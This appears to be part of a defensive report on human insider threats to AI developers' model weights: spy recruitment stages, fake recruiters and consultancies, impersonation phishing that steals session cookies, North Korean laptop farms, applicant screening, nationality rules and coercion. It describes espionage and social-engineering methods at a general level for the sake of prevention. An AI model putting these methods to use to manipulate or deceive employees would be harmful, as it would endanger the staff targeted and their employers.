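| Stage | What the officer does | What the engineer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Looks for people who could supply what the service wants | Nothing, or a connection request |
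| Assessing | Checks what she can reach and starts to learn her motives | Friendly questions about her role and whether she likes it |
| Developing | Builds a relationship and tries small requests | Paid calls, a short report, an invitation to speak |
| Recruiting | Asks her to commit | A large offer for something she knows she shouldn't share |
| Training and handling | Sets tasks, collects the results, teaches her to be careful | Precise questions, deadlines, a separate phone or app |
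| Turnover or termination | Passes her to another officer or ends contact | A new "colleague" takes over, or the messages stop |

False recruiters deliberately reveal least at the beginning, when an engineer could refuse without consequence. Burkett reproduces advice from the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, which told recruiters to let the target make the first concrete suggestions, to sound people out with half-suggestions and to keep a way out in case of refusal. An engineer who waits for an improper request before telling anyone may therefore wait for months, and by then she has taken money.

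The recruiting stage may also never become explicit. If the consultant keeps pretending to have a commercial client, the engineer just gets a bigger, better-paid assignment.

### Why people agree

The traditional explanation of why people spy is MICE: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Money is usually the most common motive. Burkett cites a study of Americans caught spying in which 47 percent of those active in the 32 years after 1947 said they did it for money, compared with 74 percent of those exposed in the 1980s. CIA training discourages coercion because coerced agents tend to be resentful and do as little as they can, though other services may judge this differently.

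Burkett thinks MICE is no longer useful, and his best example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer. In 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, planning to sell some information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the embassy's KGB counterintelligence chief, paid him and then told him that the KGB's only concern was his safety, but that it couldn't protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames responded by writing down the names of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union, a disclosure that his wish for money doesn't explain.

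Burkett's alternative, RASCLS, uses six principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. The examples on the right are hypothetical.

| Principle | How it works | What a false consultant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel they should return a favor | Pay generously for an easy first call |
| Authority | People defer to status | Claim to be a partner at a firm with famous clients |
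| Scarcity | People want what may soon be gone | Say that the client will choose an expert by Friday |
| Commitment and consistency | People act in line with what they have already done | Point out that she has answered similar questions before |
| Liking | People trust those who resemble or praise them | Admire her paper and mention the same university |
| Social proof | People copy others | Say that engineers at rival companies already take part |

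The principles behind RASCLS draw on decades of experiments, which is why Burkett calls it better founded than MICE, but the experiments he describes concern small favors. One of Cialdini's illustrations is a Boy Scout who offered him a five-dollar circus ticket, then a one-dollar chocolate bar, and sold him two bars. Burkett connects the principles to espionage through anecdotes, so RASCLS is not a tested theory of why people betray an employer.

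RASCLS helps a threat model by explaining how an engineer with no debts, grievance or cause might end up helping an outsider, which is a reason to watch how requests grow. Burkett's example of a classic first request is an internal telephone directory. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be the list of people who can approve a copy of the weights. The six RASCLS principles don't help distinguish a spy from a headhunter, because honest salespeople use them too.

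### How professional networks help a recruiter choose

A profile on LinkedIn or a similar site typically lists a person's employer, job title, projects and former colleagues. Some people add a security clearance, and members can tell recruiters that they are open to offers. An intelligence officer once had to attend a conference or cultivate a mutual friend to learn these things. AI engineers' papers, recorded talks and public code, taken together, often also show who works on training methods and who runs the systems that store and serve models.

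In 2021, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned about fake profiles. The BBC's *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets* reports that one of its concerns was that when one person accepted a request, their colleagues would become more willing to accept one too. The offers can look ordinary. Security Magazine's *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn* (2021) mentions speaking, business and travel opportunities.

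Western agencies have repeated this warning. In April 2025, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned current and former government employees that foreign intelligence services pose as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks. On June 3, 2026, the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint bulletin, which the American Enterprise Institute's *China’s LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026) calls unprecedented. According to the South China Morning Post's *US and ‘Five Eyes’ allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat* (2026), the FBI, MI5 and other agencies said that Chinese spies use networking sites to recruit people with access to classified information. Model weights are not usually classified, so an AI engineer could assume the bulletin doesn't apply to them.

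The organization behind an offer may also be real. *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) reports an MI5 alert that the China General Technology Research Institute funds academic research for China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. MI5 also said that more than 100 UK-linked academics had worked on the institute's projects. China rejects the allegations. The academics may not have known who was paying, and if MI5 is right, checking that the institute existed would have falsely reassured them.

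### What the British figures count

The best-known figures on false approaches come from MI5. In 2021, it said it knew of more than 10,000 cases over five years in which "malicious profiles" had approached UK nationals. Civil Service World's *Civil servants warned of spying link to social media contacts* reports that MI5 called this a conservative estimate. Publicity for a later government app gave 10,000 as the number for a single year. The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale* reports that MI5's director, Ken McCallum, said in 2023 that Chinese spies had tried to contact over 20,000 people in Britain online.

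The first figure covers hostile profiles in general, and the second covers only China. Both count only the approaches MI5 found out about, which depends partly on how hard it looked. The figures therefore don't show that approaches doubled in two years, and they don't measure how many people replied or gave away information.

The figures don't give a rate for AI engineers either. If 20,000 approaches were spread evenly over Britain's 12.8 million professionals, they would reach about one person in 640. But intelligence services choose their targets, and an engineer with access to a leading model's weights is surely more attractive than most.

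### Three prosecutions

Court cases show how the stages fit together. None of these three concerns AI, but the methods would need little adaptation.

Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, was in debt when a supposed headhunter contacted him on LinkedIn in February 2017. The headhunter put him in touch with a man who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank, and Mallory flew to Shanghai twice that spring. His new clients gave him a phone set up for secret messages. When he returned from the second trip, customs officers in Chicago found $16,500 in undeclared cash. In May he gave US officials a partial account of the contact. When he showed investigators the phone, it displayed messages he apparently thought had disappeared, including one about being paid for information. He had received about $25,000. A jury convicted him in 2018, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

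Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, was first a target and then a recruiter. After he gave a talk in Beijing in 2015, people who said they represented Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He continued working with them after he realized they worked for Chinese intelligence. In 2018 he advertised jobs at a fake consulting company that used the name of a real one. He received more than 400 résumés, about 90 percent of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances.

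Yeo's handlers told him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work or short of money, which closely matches Burkett's description of the assessing stage. He persuaded several Americans to write reports for what he said were clients in Asia. One of them, an Army officer at the Pentagon, received at least $2,000 for a report on how a US withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. Yeo flew to the United States in November 2019 to ask the officer for classified material, but the authorities stopped him when he landed. He pleaded guilty and received a 14-month sentence.

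The third case is closest to an AI developer's situation because the target was a company engineer. In March 2017, a Chinese aeronautics university invited an employee of GE Aviation, which makes jet engines, to give a talk. He gave it that June and received $3,500 for expenses and a fee. There he met Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer who used a false name and claimed to represent a science association. The FBI later approached the engineer, who agreed to cooperate, and GE helped.

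Early in 2018, Xu asked for information about specifications and design processes. He then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. The list would contain no designs, but Xu could have used it to decide what to ask for next. When he traveled to Belgium to meet the engineer, Belgian police arrested him, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. A list of folder names from an AI engineer's laptop could be just as useful to someone looking for weights.

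As far as the public record shows, none of these cases began with a target who promptly reported the first message. Prompt reports aren't necessarily rare, though, because when a target reports a stranger's message and never answers it, there is usually no crime to prosecute and so no court case.

### Other approaches that begin the same way

An unexpected message from a recruiter or expert may also come from hackers who don't want a long relationship with the engineer. The engineer can't tell at first whether the sender wants one, and the defenses differ for the two cases.

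| | Long-term recruitment | False job interview | Impersonation to steal a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender wants | Her continuing help | Malware on her computer | Her account |
| Who the sender claims to be | A consultant, recruiter or academic | A recruiter, often for an attractive employer | A real person she may know of |
| Usual time before the harmful step | Months | Days | Days |
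| The harmful step | She shares non-public information | She runs a file or command | She logs in through a link |
| Most useful defense | Early reporting and clear rules on outside work | A separate computer for tests | A login method that resists phishing |

North Korean hackers use fake job interviews to infect software developers' computers. In 2023, Unit 42 described a campaign it named Contagious Interview, in which the supposed employer asked developers to download and run code as part of an interview. The code installed malware that stole credentials and gave the hackers remote access. In a later variation, a website for recorded interviews showed candidates a fake camera error and a command to paste in to fix it. The hackers mostly seem to want cryptocurrency, but an engineer who takes the test on a work laptop may also give them her employer's passwords and access keys.

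The offer doesn't have to be a job. TechRadar's *Hackers are using LinkedIn as the ultimate phishing tool* recalls a North Korean operation in early 2021 that used elaborate fake personas to break into the computers of security researchers. Some of the personas proposed joint research and then sent a software project with malicious code in it. (North Koreans who use false identities to get hired are a separate problem, which applicant screening has to address.)

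Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) provides the clearest recent example of impersonation, by a suspected Chinese group that the security company calls TA419. In February 2026, the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee in an email to a think-tank analyst. In the subject line, it asked for feedback on the military use of Claude (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). From July 8, it wrote to AI policy specialists posing as Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker (Mascellino, 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*).

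The July messages were harmless in themselves. They invited the target to join an AI policy committee that didn't exist or to help with a Senate report on export controls. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake OneDrive login page. The page passed what they typed to Microsoft in real time, so the login worked, even with a one-time code, and the group kept the session cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in. Mascellino adds that the page ticked "Keep me signed in" so the stolen session would last longer.

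One target was Alex Engler, a former White House official. He told Reuters that the email felt "slightly, nebulously off" (*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, 2026). He checked with others in the field and realized that the sender was an impostor. His suspicion helped, but checking with others is the part of his response that a company can teach.

TA419's campaign is weaker evidence about AI engineers than the headlines suggest. It targeted fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint thought the choice of targets suggested an interest in US policymaking, not just in stealing technology. Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, servers and targets. That evidence is reasonable but indirect, and Beijing has long denied cyberespionage. But the method would work just as well on engineers, because those at different AI companies often know each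 other by name and wouldn't find a request for technical feedback from one another strange.

Impersonating someone the target respects is an established method. In 2025, suspected Chinese hackers posed as the chair of the House China committee in emails about trade policy, according to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025). Paul Hastings' *Chinese cyber actors impersonate House committee chair* describes Iranian and North Korean groups that pose as journalists or scholars. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes wider campaigns that use the branding of ChatGPT or Claude. An ordinary email filter is more likely to catch those campaigns than to catch a single polite message written to one person.

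### The problem of genuine offers

AI engineers often change jobs through messages from strangers, so telling staff to ignore such messages is impractical. Rival companies sometimes make sudden, very large offers. Expert networks, which arrange calls between investors and specialists, pay people hundreds of dollars an hour to explain how an industry works. A flattering message that offers a high fee is therefore weak evidence of whether the sender is genuine.

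A recruiter's first message is weak evidence of whether the recruiter is genuine. Suppose 1,000 engineers each receive 50 unsolicited offers a year, and 10 of those 50,000 offers come from an intelligence service. A rule that catches all 10 and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the rest would produce about 1,010 alerts, of which about 1 percent would be real. These numbers are invented, but any rule based on the first message will have this problem if hostile approaches are rare.

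The content of later requests is more informative. A legitimate client may want to know how companies generally serve large models to customers, but a question about how the engineer's own company does it is a concern largely regardless of who asks. Around 2011, US prosecutors won convictions against several people who had used Primary Global Research, a genuine expert network in California, to pass hedge funds confidential information about technology companies. The disclosures were crimes even though the clients were real investors. So the engineer only needs to notice that someone is paying for information her employer hasn't published, without working out whether the consultant is a spy.

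Small details that help someone steal weights, such as which transfers trigger an alert or which contractors maintain the servers, don't sound like trade secrets in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that a culture of open discussion makes AI researchers receptive to questions. A company should write down examples of these details, because telling people not to share confidential information helps only those who already know what is confidential.

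Reputable expert networks usually tell their experts not to share confidential information, and many don't let them discuss their current employer. It is a bad sign if a consultancy has no such rules, but having them is little evidence that it is legitimate, since a false consultancy can copy them.

An AI developer could go further and ban paid consulting for anyone with access to weights. This would remove false recruiters' most convenient cover story, and well-paid engineers would lose little. But some may take the calls anyway and hide them, and an outsider who knows about a hidden payment can threaten to expose it. A ban seems right for the small group that can copy weights, as long as someone who has broken it can still come forward. For everyone else, requiring advance approval is probably enough.

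### What to do when a message arrives

Britain's "Think Before You Link" campaign, now run by the NPSA, gives staff four steps: recognize the profile, realize the potential threat, report it to the security manager, and remove it from the network. The steps are easy to remember, but they depend heavily on the first, and job seekers will want to talk to people they don't recognize. A procedure for AI engineers can allow these conversations and specify when they must end.

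1. *Check the sender through a separate channel before opening a link or file.* Use a phone number or address found independently, or ask someone who knows the person. A reply to the same message only reaches the same sender.
2. *Keep tests and calls off work equipment.* Don't run a recruiter's code, install a special meeting program or paste in a command on any computer that holds work accounts. A genuine employer can offer a test that runs in a browser.
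3. *Ask who the final client is and what the work is for.* Some clients have good reasons for privacy, but security or legal staff should then decide whether the call can go ahead.
4. *Stop when a question concerns non-public details of the employer.* This applies even if the question is small, the fee has already arrived or the client seems respectable.
5. *Report it that day.* Also report a request to switch to a private messaging app, a paid trip abroad, or a fee far above the value of the work, even if nobody has asked for anything secret.

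The first step works well against TA419's method, because the real Lynne Parker could say that she hadn't written. It works poorly against long-term recruitment. Yeo was a real doctoral student, and a real university invited the GE engineer, so the later steps concern what the sender asks for.

Proofpoint gave similar advice about checking through an independent medium. It also recommended passkeys, which are login credentials that work only on the genuine website, so an engineer fooled by a fake page can't give it her passkey. A developer should require passkeys for every account that could be used to reach the weights, since they protect people who forget to check.

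Early reports are useful mainly because the security team can compare them. One engineer knows only that a consultant is interested in storage systems. If four engineers report similar approaches, and all four administer the servers that hold the weights, the team can see a pattern that none of them could have seen alone. The team should thank each person quickly, warn others who do similar work and pass serious cases to the national authorities. It shouldn't ask an engineer to pretend to cooperate in order to gather evidence. The GE engineer did that under the FBI's direction, and trying it without such direction could put someone in danger.

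### Evidence about AI staff and about training

There is little public evidence that intelligence services are patiently recruiting AI engineers. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). These officials may well know of secret cases that outsiders can't check. The concern among RAND's workshop experts is also a considered judgment rather than a count of incidents.

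The evidence is firmer for hacking attempts against AI staff. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, had posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and emailed malware to employees' work and personal addresses. OpenAI said its security systems blocked the emails to work accounts. A threat model can therefore list deceptive messages to AI staff as observed, and long-term recruitment of AI engineers as likely by analogy with aviation and government.

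It is also hard to say whether awareness training works. Government Security Profession's *Think Before You Link to the Civil Service and beyond* (2021) reports over 85,000 views and almost a quarter of a million impressions for a short run of LinkedIn advertisements. These figures measure the campaign's reach, not its effect on behavior. The campaign's guidance advises organizations to evaluate reporting statistics afterward. Those are a better measure of behavior, although a rise in reports could mean either that staff are more alert or that they are being approached more often.

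The University of Portsmouth's *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 people in Britain who use social media for their careers. Of these, 77 percent had received connection requests from strangers, more than half weren't confident they could spot a fake profile, and 22 percent didn't understand what counts as confidential information. The university concludes that fake profiles are a leading cause of security breaches, which a survey about people's experiences and confidence can't establish. It also concludes that staff need better training. The survey supports this only in part, because it shows a gap in knowledge but doesn't test whether training closes it.

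Trials of phishing training give some reason to doubt that training will help staff much in recognizing false recruiters. At UC San Diego Health, researchers sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months, and trained staff fell for them only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. Recruitment may be easier to teach people to recognize, because it unfolds over months and leaves time to ask a colleague, but it may also be harder, because the target comes to like the recruiter.

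An AI developer could test the training by giving it to half its teams first and comparing how many unusual offers each half reports, and how soon. It could also send staff simulated consulting offers, but being deceived by their own employer could easily destroy the trust that reporting depends on. Until there is better evidence, the developer should treat training as a way to get more reports, not as a reason to loosen any limit on access to the weights.

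## Screening applicants for placed agents and false identities

Unlike a recruited employee, a placed candidate is loyal to someone else before her first day, so her managers may never see a change in her behavior. She may be an excellent employee for years, because good work is a reliable way to get more access.

RAND's experts expected placement to fail most of the time for any attacker weaker than a state. North Korea's workers are the best-documented current example of placement. North Korea is a state, but it seems to spend little on each applicant and still gets people hired in large numbers.

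### North Korean workers under false identities

Sanctions bar American companies from hiring people in North Korea, so the country's IT workers apply for remote jobs under other people's names. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, describes how one group did it.

1. The group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at over 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024.
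2. The employers sent work laptops to addresses in the United States, where accomplices kept them running in "laptop farms," homes that hosted many such machines.
3. The accomplices attached hardware that let workers overseas control the laptops, so the employers thought the workers were in the country.
4. Shell companies with no staff or business collected millions of dollars from the employers and sent much of it abroad.

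Two Americans, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, were sentenced to nine years and just under eight years in prison, respectively. Their scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million and cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damages.

One victim was a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. For about ten weeks in early 2024, someone overseas used a company laptop to open technical files, including some under arms-export controls. The Justice Department doesn't mention model weights among the stolen data.

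Security companies' figures suggest that the problem is much larger than this case. CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that the workers had infiltrated in 12 months, a rise of 220 percent, according to Fortune (2025). *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025) links over 130 identities tracked for Okta, a company that sells login systems, to more than 6,500 first interviews at over 5,000 companies. At most 10 percent of the candidates reached a follow-up interview. The two companies' figures can't be combined into a success rate, because Okta counted interviews rather than successful infiltrations.

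In Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025), nine security officials said every Fortune 500 company they had met had mistakenly hired a North Korean IT worker. This sample may be skewed, since companies with a problem may be more likely to talk to security officials.

AI companies receive these applications too. Google has said that North Koreans applied for its jobs, and Conant and Tilley found a marked rise in interviews at AI-focused organizations from mid-2023. They think the workers are probably just responding to the growing number of AI jobs.

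Employers often can't identify these workers from their work. Fortune describes them testing code, discussing bugs and joining video meetings like anyone else. NBC News' *He was a perfect hire* profiles one suspected operative who usually started by 5 a.m. and often worked six days a week.

Paperwork and computer activity are more likely to expose applicants with false identities. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) reports that KnowBe4, a security training company, detected a North Korean worker it had just hired when his work laptop began loading malware. The Hacker News' *Researchers Built a Fake Crypto Startup* (2026) describes researchers who invented a cryptocurrency startup and hired three suspects to watch them. The first claimed to live in Texas but supplied a California driver's license and a New York bank account. The researchers also found signs that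 the license image had been processed with Google's AI tools.

### How a patient state placement would differ

Most North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities want wages. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) describes espionage and extortion as outliers and says the workers seem to choose targets based on which remote jobs are available. A state that wanted a leading model's weights would probably choose its targets differently.

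| | North Korean IT worker | Candidate placed to steal weights (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Usually stolen or invented | Probably real |
| Preparation | A tailored résumé and interview practice | Years of study and relevant jobs |
| Employers approached | Thousands | A handful |
| Place of work | Remote | Wherever the access is |
| Main aim | Wages | The weights |

The North Korean cases are good evidence that many companies fail to verify that applicants are who they claim to be. They also show that someone with an outside loyalty can remain on the payroll for a long time. Axios mentions a small cryptocurrency company that employed North Korean workers for almost two years. But these cases are weak evidence of how many people states have placed under their real names, and a developer that catches every false identity may still hire such a person.

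A worker who took the job for the wages can also become a spy later. Conant and Tilley warn that North Korea's espionage units could use the access these workers already have, and report seeing early signs of this. A developer that discovers such a worker should therefore treat the case as a possible theft by a state, even if the worker seems to have only collected a salary.

### What each check can reveal

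According to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, the Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI were already vetting staff and applicants more closely. Most of the usual screening checks work best against applicants who lie about their past.

The company should compare the applicant's face with an official document and repeat this identity check on the first day of work. A database search alone isn't enough, because the North Korean workers often base their personas on real people with genuine records. Screening can work at this stage. Underhill (2026), in *New North Korean AI Hiring Scheme Targets US Companies*, describes a suspected operative who failed to get a job at a cybersecurity company using a stolen identity and an AI-generated résumé. But an identity check can't establish the loyalties of an applicant who uses her own name.

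Okta found North Korean workers abusing legitimate LinkedIn profiles, so a profile that matches an applicant's résumé may belong to someone else. It is safer to check employment history by contacting former employers through details found independently. Even a true history doesn't rule out placement, since an applicant may have taken an earlier job to qualify for this one.

Live interviews expose some impostors, though software can alter an applicant's face or voice during a video call. Conant and Tilley recommend checking that the same person appears at every round and asking about the area where the applicant claims to live. Meeting applicants in person is better. A well-prepared agent who applies under her real name should pass all these checks.

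A company can check for a false identity with little extra effort when it delivers a new employee's laptop. Checking the employee's face again and handing over the laptop in person makes a laptop farm much harder to run, although an accomplice could pose as the employee. If the company has to ship the laptop, it should send it only to a verified address, then look for remote-control hardware and logins that don't fit the claimed location.

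References are weak evidence if the applicant chooses them. The Wangs' shell companies made overseas workers seem to belong to real American businesses, and a shell company could also supply a referee. An AI developer can often find an applicant's former managers or co-authors itself. They may reveal that the applicant exaggerated a role, but they may also honestly recommend a placed candidate.

Conflict-of-interest questions come closest to asking about loyalty. They cover outside jobs, investments, advisory work for governments, and talent programs, through which a state offers researchers money or posts. ITIF (2025), an American technology policy think tank, says that Chinese programs such as Thousand Talents have used engineers inside US companies to obtain trade secrets. Membership doesn't prove theft, and a spy can lie on the form, but a false answer gives the company grounds to act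 without proving espionage.

Most of these checks might find little on an applicant like the Saudi employee whom the FBI arrested at OpenAI in October, accused of planting a recording device. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, report that he had studied at MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for over a decade. He was also a part-time partner in a venture fund focused on the Middle East. A conflict-of-interest form should have revealed the fund, but many honest engineers have similar outside roles.

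### What a government clearance adds

A security clearance is a government's decision that someone may see classified information. American investigators check criminal and financial records, ask about foreign contacts and interview people who know the applicant. Some positions also require a polygraph test, whose accuracy is disputed. Investigators can also consult intelligence records that no company can see. These records may offer the best chance of identifying a placed candidate who has lied only about her loyalty.

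A company can't order this investigation on its own for an employee who handles model weights, because a US agency has to sponsor it and the job has to involve classified information. Feith proposed in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, that the government give leading AI developers vetting support. That could give them some of the benefit without making their research classified.

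Clearances have failed in well-known cases. Ana Montes had agreed to spy for Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she kept her access until her arrest in 2001. RAND lists her under "bribes and cooperation", but she fits "candidate placement" at least as well. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen began spying after they joined the CIA and the FBI, and they kept their clearances for years. More recently, federal investigators found that a serving soldier with a secret clearance had taken money to host computers for North Korean workers, according to The Stack.

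Clearance vetting may still help despite these cases. Several million Americans hold clearances, and courts have convicted very few of them of spying. The low number of convictions doesn't measure how much vetting helps, though, because nobody knows how many spies remain undetected or how many people would have spied if the government had hired them without checks. A developer should treat a clearance as evidence that investigators found nothing serious at the time, and limit what cleared employees can copy just as it does for other employees.

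### The argument over nationality

Clearances are also generally restricted to citizens, so requiring them would exclude most foreign researchers. Some politicians want AI developers to consider nationality directly. In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employed, how many of these had privileged access to model weights, and which roles were closed to them.

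The strongest security argument for such limits is that even loyal Chinese engineers could be pressured into helping Beijing. The senators' letter, published in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), cites a report that Beijing intimidates Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on advanced AI. Those with family or money in China are especially exposed. New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports that eleven senators made a similar case about national laboratories in January, arguing that vetting isn't enough because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services. They have a point, since vetting examines someone's past, and that person can still be threatened after it ends.

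H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, told the House Intelligence Committee in July that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to embed spies in American companies. The former officials DiMolfetta quoted wanted more counterintelligence, but none proposed screening by nationality. Feith also focused on conduct, privileged access and undisclosed affiliations, and said that security measures should protect civil liberties.

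The OpenAI arrest revived calls to focus on hiring US citizens. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes coverage in which Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril and the investor Shaun Maguire argued for this. A citizens-only rule would have excluded the suspect, who had a green card. But prosecutors hadn't charged him with foreign espionage, and the government hadn't said whether he acted alone, so the arrest was weak support for a rule aimed at foreign agents.

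American law restricts how companies can screen applicants. Employers generally can't reject people because of their national origin, and a separate law protects citizens, refugees and most green-card holders from discrimination based on citizenship status. There are exceptions, such as when a regulation or government contract requires citizenship. A company may usually decline to sponsor a work visa, but it would run a serious legal risk if it rejected an American citizen because she was born in China. Other countries' laws differ, so a developer with offices abroad needs legal advice in each country.

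A nationality rule would also exclude a large share of the people who can do the work. In April, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team estimated that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American, and called foreign hires a "national strategic asset." OpenAI has a stake in hiring them, but China is the largest source of top AI researchers, and those whom American companies turn away may well join competitors there.

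Citizenship does not guarantee loyalty either. Ames, Hanssen and Montes were all American citizens, and Americans ran the laptop farms. If companies trusted citizens automatically, a foreign service would have an obvious reason to recruit them.

The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, shows the risk of treating ties to a country as suspicious. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, of hiding his work with a Chinese university. An FBI agent admitted at the trial that he had used false information about Hu, and a judge acquitted Hu in 2021. Prosecutors also charged Gang Chen of MIT with hiding Chinese affiliations, then dropped the case in 2022 after learning that he hadn't been required to disclose them. The program also produced convictions, but these two cases show why a company should ask precise questions on conflict-of-interest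 forms and let people correct their answers before it treats an omission as a lie.

Suspicion can also spread from foreign citizens to Americans. Legis1 reports that at a House hearing on Chinese espionage in June, Representative Ro Khanna questioned the witness Michael Lucci about past posts calling for Chinese Americans to lose their citizenship. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that other speakers warned against broad anti-China measures.

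### Screening by role and access

The number of people with access may matter more than their nationality. Suppose 200 people can read a model's weights and 40 of them are citizens of a hostile state. Suppose also that each of the 40 has a 1 percent chance of working for that state, and each of the other 160 has a 0.1 percent chance.

The expected number of such insiders is 0.56 (40 × 0.01 + 160 × 0.001). Removing all 40 lowers it to 0.16, but nearly all of them are innocent. Cutting the group from 200 to 20 with the same mix of nationalities lowers it to 0.056. Under either policy, a determined state would concentrate on whoever still had access, so the real reductions would be smaller. Shrinking the group still lowers the expected number more, even though the example assumes a large difference between nationalities.

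The senators' letter also asked how many people in total had privileged access to weights and how that number had changed. Any developer can usefully ask the same questions and then match its screening to what each role can access.

| Access | Screening before access begins |
|---|---|
| No route to the weights | Identity, employment history, laptop handed over in person |
| Could help someone reach them, for example by managing backups or approving accounts | The same, plus references the company finds itself and disclosure of outside work |
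| Can read or copy them | The same, plus a detailed interview about outside ties, a period in a less sensitive role, and government vetting support if available |

Everyone in a role, including citizens, should answer the same questions. Questions about relatives abroad will still affect immigrants more, so the company should use the answers mainly to decide who might need protection from threats, rather than to reject people.

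The company should screen people again when they move to a more sensitive role, because a placed agent may first apply for a job with little access. Contractors need the same treatment as employees. Conant and Tilley recommend requiring vendors to match the company's own identity checks, monitoring and access controls, since a worker at an outsourcing firm may serve several clients.

Researchers quoted after the OpenAI arrest in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) also called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. These controls apply to placed candidates whom screening has missed. A period in a less sensitive role should deter someone who needs quick results, but a state that has spent years preparing a candidate can probably wait another year.

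## Protecting staff and the company from coercion

An applicant who answers every screening question honestly can still come under pressure after joining. In a filing before its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Such filings list many things that never happen, so the warning shows that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously but is not evidence that anyone has tried it.

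### Six forms of pressure

| Pressure | Who can apply it | What the employee can do |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to the employee | Anyone who can find her address | Call the police, tell the company, stay somewhere else |
| Threats to relatives abroad | Mainly the state where they live | Keep the messages, promise nothing, get advice before replying |
| Legal compulsion by a home state | A state that can reach her, her passport or her property | Get a lawyer, stay out of that country |
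| Debt | Lenders, criminals, or a "friend" who offers to pay | Ask the company or a debt adviser for help first |
| Sexual blackmail | Anyone with compromising images, real or faked | Keep the evidence, don't pay, report it |
| A small breach the blackmailer asked for | Whoever asked for it | Report the breach before the next request |

Some forms of coercion are less obvious than a threat of violence. The Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* (2026) includes passport revocation and refusal of consular services among the methods governments use against people abroad. An engineer on a work visa may be unable to travel or extend her stay without a valid passport, so a consulate can pressure her by not renewing it.

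The best recent figure on sexual blackmail is one person's rough estimate for one company. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, or seduction attempts, had nearly doubled in a year, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation.

The case of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, shows how a small breach can become leverage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman with a Chinese government contact, paid for Bergersen's trips to Las Vegas and his gambling there. Kuo asked to see unrestricted reports from Bergersen's office, then restricted and classified ones. A hidden FBI camera recorded Bergersen saying that he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared one of the reports. Kuo reassured him that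 he would only take notes, but a less friendly handler could have threatened to expose him.

### Coercion among convicted spies

Herbig worked for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research center, and studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses. Coders used public sources to judge what motives each person had and which was strongest.

| Began spying | People | Coercion was the only or main motive | Coercion played any part | Known to have foreign relatives |
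|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 5 | 7 | 36 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 0 | 2 | 31 |

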